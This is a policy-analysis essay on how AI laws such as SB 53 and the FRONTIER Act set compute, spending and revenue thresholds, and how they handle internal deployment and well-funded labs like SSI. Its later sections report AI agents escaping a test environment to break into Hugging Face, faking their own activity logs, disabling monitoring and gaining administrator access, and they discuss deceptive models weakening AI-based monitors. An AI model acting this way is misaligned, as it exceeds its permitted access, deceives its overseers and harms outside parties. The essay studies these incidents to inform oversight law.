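Developers keep finding ways to reach the same performance with fewer operations. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) collects several estimates of how fast this happens. One, based on the falling price of using open-weight models, implies that efficiency improves 3.22-fold a year after excluding the effect of better hardware (90 percent confidence interval 1.54 to 6.75). Another, based on 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023, is that the pretraining compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months, which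 is about a 2.7-fold improvement a year.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) gives three estimates of algorithmic progress, each about threefold or fourfold a year. The two papers draw on some of the same research, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

If the cost of training a model with a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, matching a model that costs $1 billion today will cost about $37 million in three years. A spending threshold of $1 billion would still cover the leading companies, which would have moved on to more expensive models, but it would miss a company that reached the same dangerous ability three years after them.

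The threefold rate leaves out cheaper chips. With them included, the cost falls about 4.5-fold a year, to around $11 million after three years. The company would also have to pay for researchers, data and failed experiments, but its full budget could be many times that amount and still fall short of $1 billion.

Companies that copy the leaders may improve faster than this. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looked for models that matched earlier ones with less compute and found that the compute needed fell between twofold and 400-fold a year, with a median of about tenfold. The paper calls this method "quite unreliable" because it had so little data. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, used a similar approach and estimated a 60-fold yearly reduction.

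A sixtyfold rate can't continue for long, because after three years it would bring the cost of a $1 billion model below $5,000. A commenter on the essay's LessWrong version thought sixtyfold was too high, but that threefold was too low for companies catching up. That seems the most reasonable view, since these companies can train on a better model's answers, and estimates based only on pretraining leave this out.

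Algorithmic efficiency doesn't improve at a steady yearly rate. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that it improved about 3,360-fold over roughly a decade, an average of 2.25-fold a year. At 2023 levels of compute, the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, accounted for 72 percent of the measured gains (on a logarithmic scale). A threshold could therefore stay fairly accurate for several years and then become badly wrong within a single year.

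The paper also found much smaller gains for small models. At 10^16 operations, efficiency may have improved only twentyfold over the decade. But even an $11 million training run would use billions of times more compute than that, so this finding is little reason to worry less about well-funded start-ups.

The table shows where two thresholds would have to be after three years. It assumes that each year, frontier compute grows fivefold, spending grows 3.5-fold, efficiency improves threefold and chips improve by 49 percent. It also assumes that a company's whole research budget changes in proportion to its training costs.

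| Aim | Threshold now at 10^26 operations | Threshold now at $1 billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| Stay equally close to the frontier | 1.25 × 10^28 operations | $43 billion |
| Keep covering the same ability | 3.7 × 10^24 operations | $11 million |

The spending threshold has to rise less than the compute threshold to keep up with the frontier (43-fold rather than 125-fold), but it has to fall more to keep covering the same level of ability (about 90-fold rather than 27-fold). Both differences arise because chips get cheaper, which lets the leaders increase compute faster than spending and lets followers reach an old level of compute for less money.

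A revenue threshold is even harder to adjust for danger. A company can build a dangerous model before it has any customers, so any revenue threshold, however low, could miss the company.

### A training-cost threshold of $100 million

SB 1047 and the first version of the RAISE Act set a threshold of $100 million for the compute needed to train one model. The amount of compute that $100 million buys changes with the price of chips, but the threshold doesn't account for a company's total budget.

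At current rates, $100 million will buy about 3.3 times as many operations in three years as it does today, so the threshold will exempt much larger models. That is reasonable if the law is meant to follow the frontier, but not if one of those models is as dangerous as a model that cost $200 million three years earlier.

The training-cost threshold falls behind the most expensive training runs at the same 3.5-fold rate as a company's spending threshold. But as efficiency improves, leading companies can build more of their useful models for less than $100 million each. A training-cost test doesn't cover those models, while a test of yearly research spending still covers the company that develops them.

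Adjusting the threshold for inflation, as SB 1047 would have done, makes little difference. At 3 percent inflation, a $100 million threshold would rise to about $109 million in three years, but it would have to reach $4.3 billion to keep up with the frontier.

### How many models and how many companies

People who complain that compute thresholds will soon cover too many models often rely on a forecast from Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). The law firm Baker Botts also cited the forecast in an article on SB 53.

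Epoch AI first projected the compute of the largest training run from investment, chip performance and the length of the run. It then estimated how many models developers would release each year and how their compute would compare with that of the largest run. In the main forecast, about 10 models pass 10^26 operations by 2026, 30 by the start of 2027, 80 by 2028 and 235 by 2030.

The 2030 total ranges from 61, if investment levels off and only one or two developers keep up with the most expensive runs, to 528, if AI proves very profitable and many developers compete. Raising the threshold to 10^27 only delays the growth, because more than 100 models pass that level by 2030 in the main forecast.

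These totals include every qualifying model since the first, even if its developer has stopped offering it. They also count a base model and its later versions once, so DeepSeek-V3 and the reasoning model DeepSeek built from it are a single entry. A law that required a separate report for each version would cover many more models. The forecast covers only publicly known models.

The forecast is about models, but the American laws impose duties on developers. One company can release many models, so growth in the number of models isn't enough to support Baker Botts's expectation that "far more companies" would come under SB 53. If the average developer had released eight of the 235 models, there would be about 29 developers. Epoch AI didn't estimate the number of developers and listed it as a subject for future work.

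METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) gives a rough idea of how many companies are at or near the frontier. Sixteen companies agreed in May 2024 to publish policies for managing severe risks, and four joined later. By December 2025, twelve companies had published one, including large companies such as Google and Microsoft and start-ups such as Magic. Some of the twelve may never have trained a model with 10^26 operations, and some developers outside the group may have done so. Still, the number at or near the frontier seems closer to a dozen than to a hundred.

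At least five of the twelve (Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia) have had more than $500 million in annual revenue for over a decade. They clearly meet the states' revenue test, so changes in coverage come mainly from independent labs such as Anthropic. A lab with $20 million in revenue this year will pass $500 million in three years if its revenue triples annually. The number of large frontier developers is therefore also likely to grow under the state laws, unless labs fail or merge.

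The number of companies that spend more than $1 billion a year on frontier research is less certain, because companies rarely report that spending separately. The nearest estimate is Ball and Ramakrishnan's count of five to ten American frontier firms in mid-2025, but it included firms because they were building frontier systems, regardless of their total research budgets. The FRONTIER Act would help by creating a public register of large frontier developers, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

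A legislature could also set the threshold at a fraction of the compute used for the largest training run, such as one-tenth. In Epoch AI's main forecast, 11 models released in 2030 exceed that threshold, compared with the 235 that will have exceeded 10^26 operations by then. The legislature would never have to update the number. But a developer would need to know how much compute its rivals had used, which they often keep secret, and might not learn until after training whether the law covered its model.

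### California's yearly recommendations

Only the legislature can change SB 53's thresholds. The California Department of Technology must make the first of its yearly recommendations by January 1, 2027. It collected public comments until June 1, 2026, and had not published its report by early December.

The department must consider how to make "frontier model" apply to models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development" and "frontier developer" apply to developers who are themselves at the frontier. If it followed these instructions closely, it would recommend raising the compute threshold as the largest training runs grew. It would have less reason to recommend lowering the threshold when models trained with less compute became dangerous, although the law's purpose of managing catastrophic risk could support doing so.

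The department must also match any definition in a federal law or regulation, as far as this is consistent with SB 53's purposes. If Congress adopted a threshold and a federal agency later raised it, the department would normally have to recommend the same change.

Even a quick response would take a year. If the department recommends a new threshold in January 2027 and legislators pass it that autumn as an ordinary California statute, it would take effect on January 1, 2028. If compute keeps growing fivefold a year, the largest training runs would by then use about 100 times as much as when Grok 3 came out.

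Maldonado notes that the European Commission can raise or lower the AI Act's compute threshold without a new statute.

### The FRONTIER Act's power to raise thresholds but not lower them

Under the U.S. House of Representatives text of the FRONTIER Act, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could raise the bill's thresholds by regulation but could not lower them. These are the 10^26-operation threshold and the revenue and spending thresholds for the two higher tiers. The Under Secretary would have to review them at least every two years, decide whether an increase was warranted and publish the reasons. An increase could take effect no sooner than 180 days after the final rule was published.

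If frontier compute grew fivefold a year and the Under Secretary used all the time the bill allows, a compute threshold set at the frontier would be about 56 times too low by the time the first increase took effect. A more active official could review the threshold sooner.

The sponsors' summary calls the rulemaking authority "narrow" but doesn't explain why it only allows raising the thresholds. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Obernolte's office, suggests a motive. It promises "clear rules of the road" for developers and protection for the public that doesn't slow innovation. If an agency can only raise the thresholds, a start-up below them knows that only Congress can lower them to cover it.

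There is also a constitutional argument for the restriction. The bill allows fines of up to $1 million a day, and elected legislators should arguably decide which new companies face them. Courts may also require this. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* discusses the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear permission from Congress to decide matters of great economic or political importance. An agency is less likely to be challenged under this doctrine for exempting companies than for extending the law to new ones. But Congress could address much of this concern by explicitly allowing the agency to lower a threshold.

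Giving a regulator the power to raise the threshold also suits a law that aims to follow the frontier, because the threshold will need to rise in most years. Congress has raised size thresholds for banks, but waiting for Congress each time would be too slow for AI.

However, the FRONTIER Act requires the Under Secretary to choose the level that best covers the models and developers "whose activities present catastrophic risk" and leaves out the rest, taking account of improvements in algorithms and hardware. Those improvements make dangerous models cheaper to build. Suppose the Under Secretary finds in 2029 that 4 × 10^24 operations are enough to give a model an ability that took 10^26 in 2026. The compute threshold should then fall by the bill's own standard, but the Under Secretary could only keep it the same or raise it.

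A mistake would also be hard to correct. If the Under Secretary raised the compute threshold to 10^27 operations and a model trained with 3 × 10^26 then turned out to be dangerous, restoring the 10^26 threshold would arguably count as a decrease, which the bill doesn't authorise. The model's developer would have no federal duty to report incidents, and because the bill also restricts state laws, a state probably couldn't impose one.

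The restriction also affects lobbying, because companies just above a threshold have a reason to press the agency to raise it, but nobody can ask the agency to lower it. Resisting that pressure takes expert staff, and *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* points out that the bill gives the new office no funding and no special authority to hire. The June draft had authorised $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which would have done much of the same work.

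Congress could set different rules for changing each threshold, depending on the duties it triggers. It could let the agency raise the revenue and spending thresholds for the two higher tiers, since this would relieve companies only of the more expensive duties. It could let the agency move the compute threshold, which determines who must report incidents at all, in either direction, but require evidence about what smaller models can do before any decrease.

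## Internal deployment and other risks that arise between releases

A developer can use a model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it. In November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Employees were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. If a law's duties begin at release, they never apply to a model that stays inside the company.

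### What release-based duties miss

Developers will probably be the earliest and most sophisticated users of their own models, as Arnold and Llerena (2026) argue in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. Developers may also run the models with fewer safeguards than customers get, especially when testing what a model can do.

Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of a developer that uses a powerful model to make money on the financial markets. The danger depends on the model, but also on the trading strategy, the staff in charge and the developer's other systems. If the developer later sells access to the model, the model's release report will come too late and mostly describe other uses.

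Automated AI research can spread a fault from one model to the next. A model with a hidden tendency to deceive people could pass that tendency on to a successor it helps build, and the developer might not notice if it also relies on the faulty model to watch for security breaches. Ball and Ramakrishnan raised this possibility in 2025, and there is now some evidence that monitoring is a weak point. METR has told Congress that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or on prompts to restrain them (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). In October 2026, OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

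Other risks don't come from any particular model. If a developer guards a secret training method badly, a foreign government could steal it and build powerful models of its own. An employee could sabotage the company's safety systems, or managers could quietly abolish the committee that was meant to prevent such failures. Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that legislators could regulate dangerous algorithms directly, because a law describing them might reveal the secrets.

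Models that seem safe separately can also be dangerous together. A developer might have a highly capable agent that lacks dangerous knowledge of biology, and a much weaker model that has it. Each could pass a safety test, but the agent might be able to use the weaker model's knowledge. Hundreds of small models that divide up a task could pose a similar problem.

### How much depends on the trigger

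These are good reasons not to tie every duty to a release, but they give less support for preferring a company trigger, because a law with a model trigger can impose duties from the start of training and cover a developer's whole conduct. Ball and Ramakrishnan's hybrid covers conduct in this way, and they accept that it would bring many of the benefits they want.

The table shows which events each kind of law would cover. The model trigger is one model above 10^26 operations, and the company trigger is $1 billion a year in research spending.

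| Event | Model trigger, duties begin at release | Model trigger, duties cover large models from the start of training | Model trigger, duties cover the whole company | Company trigger, duties cover the whole company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff use a large unreleased model for research | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A rival steals a secret training method | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Managers abolish a safety committee | No | Only if it dealt with large models | Yes | Yes |
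| Hundreds of small models work together at a big spender that also has a large model | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Hundreds of small models work together at a big spender with no large model | No | No | No | Yes |
| A developer with a small budget uses a large model internally | No | Yes | Yes | No |

Most of the improvement comes from broadening the duties. If the duties cover the whole company, the choice of trigger changes the result only in the last two rows, where the company trigger does better in one and the model trigger in the other.

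A company trigger is most useful for a developer that spends heavily but keeps its models below the compute threshold. If a lab with a $3 billion research budget runs 500 agents on its largest model, which was trained with 8 × 10^25 operations, the Carnegie wording covers the lab but SB 53 doesn't.

A company trigger can also apply earlier than a model trigger. A lab might spend $2.5 billion over two years on new training methods before it starts its first large training run. A model trigger wouldn't apply until that run begins, and by then someone may already have stolen the methods.

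Spending is also easier for outsiders to detect than a secret model. They can't estimate the training compute of a model they have never heard of, but a billion-dollar budget leaves traces in accounts, chip orders and funding documents. This advantage matters little for a developer already known to have a large model, because a model-based law covers that developer anyway.

### SB 53's framework rules on internal use

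California's SB 53, a law with a model trigger, requires transparency reports only when a developer deploys a model. The law defines deployment as letting someone outside the company use, alter or copy the model, or build it into other software. Internal use doesn't count, and neither does giving the model to an outside firm mainly for evaluation.

Large frontier developers also have duties that don't depend on a release. Their published safety frameworks must describe how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model will get around the company's oversight. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out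 a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

The framework must also cover how the developer reviews its risk assessments before using a model "extensively internally", and how it protects the weights (parameters) of unreleased models from theft or tampering.

These rules deal with some of Ball and Ramakrishnan's examples better than others. A developer that secretly abolished a safety committee described in its framework would break the law, because it must either follow the framework or publish and justify the change within 30 days. But the security rule covers only model weights, so a developer could satisfy it while leaving its secret training methods badly protected. California could extend the rule to those methods without changing the trigger.

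The law doesn't define "extensively". A developer normally has to test a model to find out whether it is dangerous, and the early tests may happen before anyone considers the model's use extensive. So the review could come too late for tests that are themselves risky. The broader rule on managing risks from internal use could cover such tests, but each company decides what to promise in its framework.

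Outsiders have trouble checking whether a company keeps these promises. According to Fortune (2026), a watchdog group accused OpenAI in February of violating SB 53 with GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model OpenAI had placed in its framework's "high" risk category for cybersecurity. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. OpenAI had released that model and described it publicly. A watchdog may not even know there is something to check when a company uses a model only internally.

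### What developers file with the state

Large frontier developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessments they make of the catastrophic risks from using their frontier models internally. The default is to do this every three months, but developers can set another reasonable schedule by informing the office in writing, and the act doesn't require the office to approve it.

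The filing rule does not itself require the developer to make an assessment, so that obligation has to come from the developer's own framework. Arnold and Llerena warn that if a law requires companies to report their assessments but sets no minimum standard for them, companies have a reason to make fewer or less rigorous ones.

Suppose a developer starts using a new model internally in January, assesses it in February and releases it in September. If the developer files at the end of each quarter, the state receives a summary in March. The public gets a transparency report in September, or learns nothing about the model if the developer never releases it.

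The internal-use summaries are confidential. The Office of Emergency Services must limit access to staff with a specific need to know, and California's public records law doesn't apply to them. From January 2027 the office must produce a yearly report with anonymized, aggregated information about safety incidents, but the act doesn't require it to report on the summaries. The act also allows state officials to forward incident reports and whistleblower reports to the legislature, the governor and the federal government, but that clause doesn't include the summaries.

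Some secrecy is sensible, because a detailed account of how a model evaded a company's controls could help an attacker. But Arnold and Llerena find it confusing that some state laws restrict the sharing of this information, since assessments of unreleased models are perhaps the most likely source of findings relevant to national security. A state emergency office alone can do little with such findings.

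### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities in what should have been a closed environment. Some of the AI agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased OpenAI model, the public broadcaster KQED reported. For the test, OpenAI had turned off filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity.

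METR found that about 1,200 agents discovered a shared message board and about 700 joined the attack, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later, according to the state's lawsuit. The incident is strong evidence that risks can arise between releases, because an unreleased model helped harm an outside company.

The incident is poor evidence for a company trigger, because OpenAI already treats itself as covered by SB 53. Yet at a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a mandatory report. The problem was the law's definition of a critical safety incident, which New York and Illinois also use.

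Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm: death or injury resulting from theft of or tampering with a model's weights, death or injury caused by loss of control, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. If a foreign government stole an unreleased model's weights, the developer might therefore have no duty to report the theft until someone was hurt.

The remaining category covers a model that uses deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. The deception must take place outside an evaluation designed to elicit it, and must show that catastrophic risk has materially increased. Arnold and Llerena, writing in July, thought the incident might meet some of these conditions but doubted that it met them all. Nobody outside OpenAI knew then whether the agents had tried to hide their actions.

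Later evidence strengthens the case that they had. Mission Local reports that in late August, more than two weeks after Snow spoke, METR found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. It is still hard to argue that a break-in with limited damage materially increased the risk of mass casualties or billion-dollar losses. Arnold and Llerena object to making incident reports conditional on increased risk, because governments need those reports to judge whether risk has increased.

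A company trigger with the same definition would have produced the same result. Ball and Ramakrishnan's periodic reports would probably have worked better, since OpenAI would have had to describe any dangerous new tendencies it had discovered, whether or not anyone was hurt. A law with either trigger could require such reports. Scott Wiener told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047, which had no test of company size, would have covered the incident.

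The investigation also left out much of what a regulator would want to know about OpenAI as an organisation. METR and Redwood Research, another AI research group, could examine only 18 days of activity, although OpenAI had noticed irregularities in May. They agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked or how it had responded. OpenAI could set these limits because it had given them access voluntarily. A law could give independent investigators access to the information that was left out.

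In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had previously opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in August and sent OpenAI a subpoena at the end of September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued on November 16.

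The suit rests on two general laws, California's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, both cited on the title page of the state Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. Neither that page nor the complaint's introduction mentions SB 53.

*California AG’s Legal Advisory on the Application of Existing Laws to AI* explains that California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits "unlawful, unfair, or fraudulent" business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI misled customers and the public about how safely it tested its models. It also claims that the company's practices are a public nuisance because they endanger the public, including institutions and critical infrastructure.

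SB 53 could still support the state's case, because California can base an unfair competition claim on an "unlawful" act, including a breach of another statute. The complaint alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and made misleading statements about its safeguards. These allegations resemble violations of SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their frameworks and bars materially false statements about how they manage catastrophic risk. But to use those rules, the state would have to show that the policies were part of OpenAI's framework, or that the statements concerned catastrophic risk as the act defines it.

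The general laws avoid these questions because they have no compute or revenue threshold and apply whether or not a company has released the model. Bonta described the principle as "don't build or test things that can hurt people without proper safeguards" (quoted in Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). But a company may not know what safeguards are "proper" until a judge decides, usually after something has gone wrong.

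The state wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices, pay civil penalties and give up profits from the conduct. Boone reports that OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. That may well be true, since Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed incidents. It supports rules that cover all of these companies, but it is a weak defence if OpenAI's safeguards were inadequate.

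The complaint also suggests that the state learned little, even by subpoena. It alleges that OpenAI recently admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that in one case agents had gained administrator-level access to critical OpenAI systems. It also accuses the company of answering the subpoenas mainly with public information and redacted messages, and of refusing to give details of all the incidents it knows about. A duty to report every serious loss of control, even if no one was injured, would have given the state a legal right to this information much earlier.

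### The EU's research exemption

In Europe, the argument is over whether the law applies to this kind of testing. The European Union's AI Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a developer puts a model on the market. Some lawyers think this exemption covers such testing, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). By mid-October 2026 the European Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. On December 4 Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month, according to Reuters.

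The exemption fits OpenAI's unreleased model better than it fits GPT-5.6 Sol. But California states in its complaint that the agents ran on experimental versions of OpenAI's models, so the company could argue that these versions were also still in development. The Commission would then have to decide whether an experimental version of a released model is a separate, unreleased model, a question that Ball and Ramakrishnan wanted to keep out of the law.

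The act does not exempt testing in real-world conditions, but that phrase refers to planned trials, and OpenAI had meant to keep its agents in a closed environment. It would be odd for a company to lose the exemption for a carefully supervised trial but keep it for an accidental escape.

As in California, a company trigger would not settle the dispute. If the EU identified developers by their research budgets but kept the exemption, OpenAI could make the same argument. European legislators could remove the doubt by narrowing the exemption to exclude tests that could seriously harm outsiders.

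### The FRONTIER Act's reports and emergency orders

The FRONTIER Act would fill several of the gaps in SB 53. The bill summary from Rep. Trahan's office lists unauthorized access to model weights and loss of control as critical safety incidents, and does not mention death or injury. Under that wording, OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face incident to the Commerce Department.

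Like SB 53, the bill would require developers to report risks from internal use, but it would also have a federal official set minimum requirements for safety frameworks. The official could require every large developer to assess a model before certain kinds of internal use, instead of letting each company decide whether to do so.

The bill's strongest power is the emergency order. The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The orders would work as follows:

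1. The Secretary makes a preliminary finding and issues a provisional order, which lasts up to 45 days. The developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent.
2. To continue the restrictions, the Secretary must make a written finding and issue a final order, which lasts up to 90 days. Renewing it requires a fresh finding.
3. The developer can ask for a fast hearing, at which the Secretary has to justify the order. It can then challenge the order in the federal courts in Washington.
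4. The Secretary must lift the order once the developer has met its conditions or the risk has passed.

A licensed organisation that checks the safety of one of the very largest developers must tell the Secretary within 72 hours of finding an imminent catastrophic risk. If the organisation took all 72 hours and the Secretary acted at once, the two orders could keep a model out of use until 138 days after the finding. Violating an order could cost a developer up to $10 million a day, and deliberate violations would be crimes.

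The federal government has already restricted models without such a procedure. According to *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by the advocacy group ARI, in June 2026 the Trump administration in effect limited how Anthropic could deploy its Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6. ARI calls the result a de facto licensing scheme and wants clear rules for such decisions. Under the FRONTIER Act, federal officials could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through an emergency order. These orders could also cover internal use, which is important because a company can still use a model itself when its release is delayed.

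An order would probably not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, because the attack lasted about two and a half days and OpenAI didn't know about it until afterwards. Even then, to issue an order, the Secretary would have needed evidence of a present or impending risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. One break-in with limited damage would hardly be enough evidence, though dozens of other losses of control might help to show such a risk.

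OpenAI's pauses show that a developer can briefly stop this kind of work. In August it paused some internal work on Astra, then unreleased, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*. From September 20 to October 1, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Both pauses were voluntary, so the company decided when it was safe to resume.

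The September pause covered several models because the weakness was in how OpenAI contained them. An emergency order applies to a frontier model, so the Secretary might need a separate finding for each model and could not restrict models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. The Secretary could still require the developer to repair its testing environment before using the restricted model again.

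Congress could also set containment rules that apply before an emergency. After the Hugging Face incident, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, wanted to add language on containing models to the FRONTIER Act (Kelley 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). If such a rule covered all of a developer's testing environments, it would also protect outsiders from smaller models tested there.

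## Capable developers that fall below the thresholds

A lab with generous investors can avoid a law's heavier duties by selling nothing. An efficient developer can avoid all of the duties by training its models with less compute than its rivals. Removing the revenue test would help with the first case but not the second, because the efficient developer's models would still be below the compute threshold.

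### Safe Superintelligence

Ilya Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) after leaving OpenAI, where he had been chief scientist. According to *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026), SSI had no product, no revenue and a valuation of $32 billion when it announced an investment from Nvidia in July 2026. SSI said the money would let it increase its computing power tenfold within a year. A month later, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that SSI had raised $7 billion and hired more than 50 people. The article put Nvidia's investment at about $5 billion, a figure neither company had disclosed.

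Neither article says how much compute SSI has used to train a model. *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet*, a July 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a lab with more than $3 billion in funding could easily have trained one with more than 10^26 operations. The money would certainly be enough, since a run of that size costs $100 million at 10^18 operations per dollar. But SSI did not say until July that its research had become "worth scaling", which suggests that its earlier runs were small. If its largest run used 2 × 10^25 operations, a run of the same length on ten times the computing power would use 2 × 10^26. SSI could therefore pass the threshold by mid-2027 even if it was well below it in mid-2026.

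SSI's spending is unknown, but most of it probably goes on computing. Even 50 employees paid $2 million each would cost only $100 million a year. The FRONTIER Act counts the full price of chips when a lab buys them, so SSI could meet the bill's $1 billion spending threshold by spending a fifth of Nvidia's reported investment on them. According to Globes, much of the money is likely to return to Nvidia through such purchases.

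SB 53 imposes no duties on SSI unless it has begun to train a model with more than 10^26 operations. If it has, it must report critical safety incidents and respect whistleblowers' rights, but it must publish a transparency report only when it deploys the model. Globes wrote that some experts believed people close to Sutskever were already testing SSI's first model. Such tests wouldn't trigger a report under SB 53 or the FRONTIER Act, because neither counts sharing a model mainly for evaluation as deployment.

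The model's rumoured design could make even the compute count uncertain. Experts told Globes that the model seems to update its own weights while it reads a document. If so, this is the continual learning that Ball and Ramakrishnan expected to cause problems for compute thresholds. Both texts include the developer's later modifications to a model in that count, but SSI could argue that its customers caused the updates by supplying the documents.

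SSI's rich investors don't change its status. At a $32 billion valuation, $5 billion would buy Nvidia about 16 percent of the company, less than the 25 percent of votes that counts as control in Ball's draft statute. Unless Nvidia controls SSI in some other way, none of Nvidia's revenue counts towards SSI's total.

Thinking Machines Lab and Reflection AI also raised large sums before they had much to sell. If either trains a model above SB 53's compute threshold, the law's basic duties will apply to it, but the heavier ones will apply only after a year in which its revenue exceeds $500 million.

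### The "Ilya loophole"

The sponsors of the Great American AI Act released their discussion draft on June 4, 2026, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The draft's $50 million revenue floor would have exempted SSI from every reporting duty.

According to the LessWrong post, a floor that exempted small start-ups would also exempt a lab with billions of dollars and no customers, such as SSI. If SSI had trained a frontier model, it "wouldn't have to tell a soul". The same commentator later called this gap the "Ilya loophole", after Ilya Sutskever.

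The FRONTIER Act removed the floor for basic duties. The table shows which duties SSI would have under each text if it had a model trained with more than 10^26 operations and still had no revenue.

| Duty or protection | SB 53 | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic report when it deploys the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Reports of critical safety incidents | Within 15 days | No | Within 72 hours |
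| Fines for failing to report | No | No duty to report | Up to $1 million a day |
| Whistleblower protection | For employees who manage safety risks | For the whole AI industry | No |
| Safety framework and internal-use summaries | No | No | No |

As the row on whistleblowers shows, the new bill also removed protections that were in the draft. These covered contractors and former employees, and *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet* points out that no contract could waive them. They would have protected an SSI employee who warned the government about a dangerous model that SSI itself had no duty to report.

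Under the FRONTIER Act, SSI would have to report incidents, but the bill wouldn't protect an employee who revealed that the company had hidden one. Employees could still use the bill's confidential channel for reports from the public. Congress could restore the draft's protections without changing the bill's thresholds.

### What the FRONTIER Act still misses

The bill's two higher tiers require both revenue and spending, so a lab with no revenue stays in the lowest tier even if it spends $10 billion over three years. A rival that spent $1 billion and had $51 million in revenue over the same period would have to write a safety framework and hire an auditor.

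This exemption is a particular problem in the case of SSI. Only large developers must send the government summaries of the risks from using their models internally, and a lab without a product does all its work internally. The U.S. House of Representatives text also limits the public register to large developers. Officials might not know that SSI had a frontier model until the company deployed it or reported an incident.

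The gap would close soon after SSI began selling a successful product. The large tier requires more than $50 million in revenue over 36 months, and SSI would reach that if about 210,000 people each paid $20 a month for a year. If this happened after the bill's first year, SSI would have 90 days to publish a framework. Under SB 53, it would need about 2.1 million such customers for a full calendar year, and the heavier duties would begin the following January.

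Congress could close the gap sooner by removing the revenue test from the large tier. Small start-ups would still be exempt, because the tier would require a frontier model and $1 billion in spending. Requiring either the revenue or the spending, instead of both, would be a worse solution, because any company with a frontier model and $50 million in revenue over three years would then need a yearly audit, however little it spent on AI.

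Congress could also require every frontier developer to register. Filing a short form costs a lab almost nothing, and the government would then know which labs to ask about.

### DeepSeek and other efficient developers

When California passed SB 53, DeepSeek's latest models fell below the law's compute threshold of 10^26 operations, as Singer and Phillips-Robins noted. DeepSeek was outside the law for that reason, not because of its revenue. Moonshot, another Chinese developer of open-weight models, would also have been outside it if its models took fewer operations than the threshold. Either company may have passed the threshold since then, or may soon, because the compute used for the largest training runs keeps growing.

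If DeepSeek passes the threshold, the FRONTIER Act could apply to it even though it is in China. The June draft didn't limit its duties to American developers, and the LessWrong post guessed that it covered DeepSeek. The FRONTIER Act's wording supports that reading, because it covers any entity "operating in interstate or foreign commerce" that has trained a frontier model and requires only that someone make the model available or use it in such commerce. An American business running DeepSeek's model would probably meet that requirement. Collecting a fine would be much harder if DeepSeek had no money or staff in the United States.

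Developers can also stay below the threshold by building on someone else's model. Maldonado lists sparse upcycling alongside distillation and pruning. In sparse upcycling, a developer copies parts of an existing model to make a larger one, then trains the copies to specialise. The new model starts with most of the old one's abilities, so its developer can use far fewer than 10^26 operations of its own. New York's deleted rule on distillation would have done little about a small company that did this.

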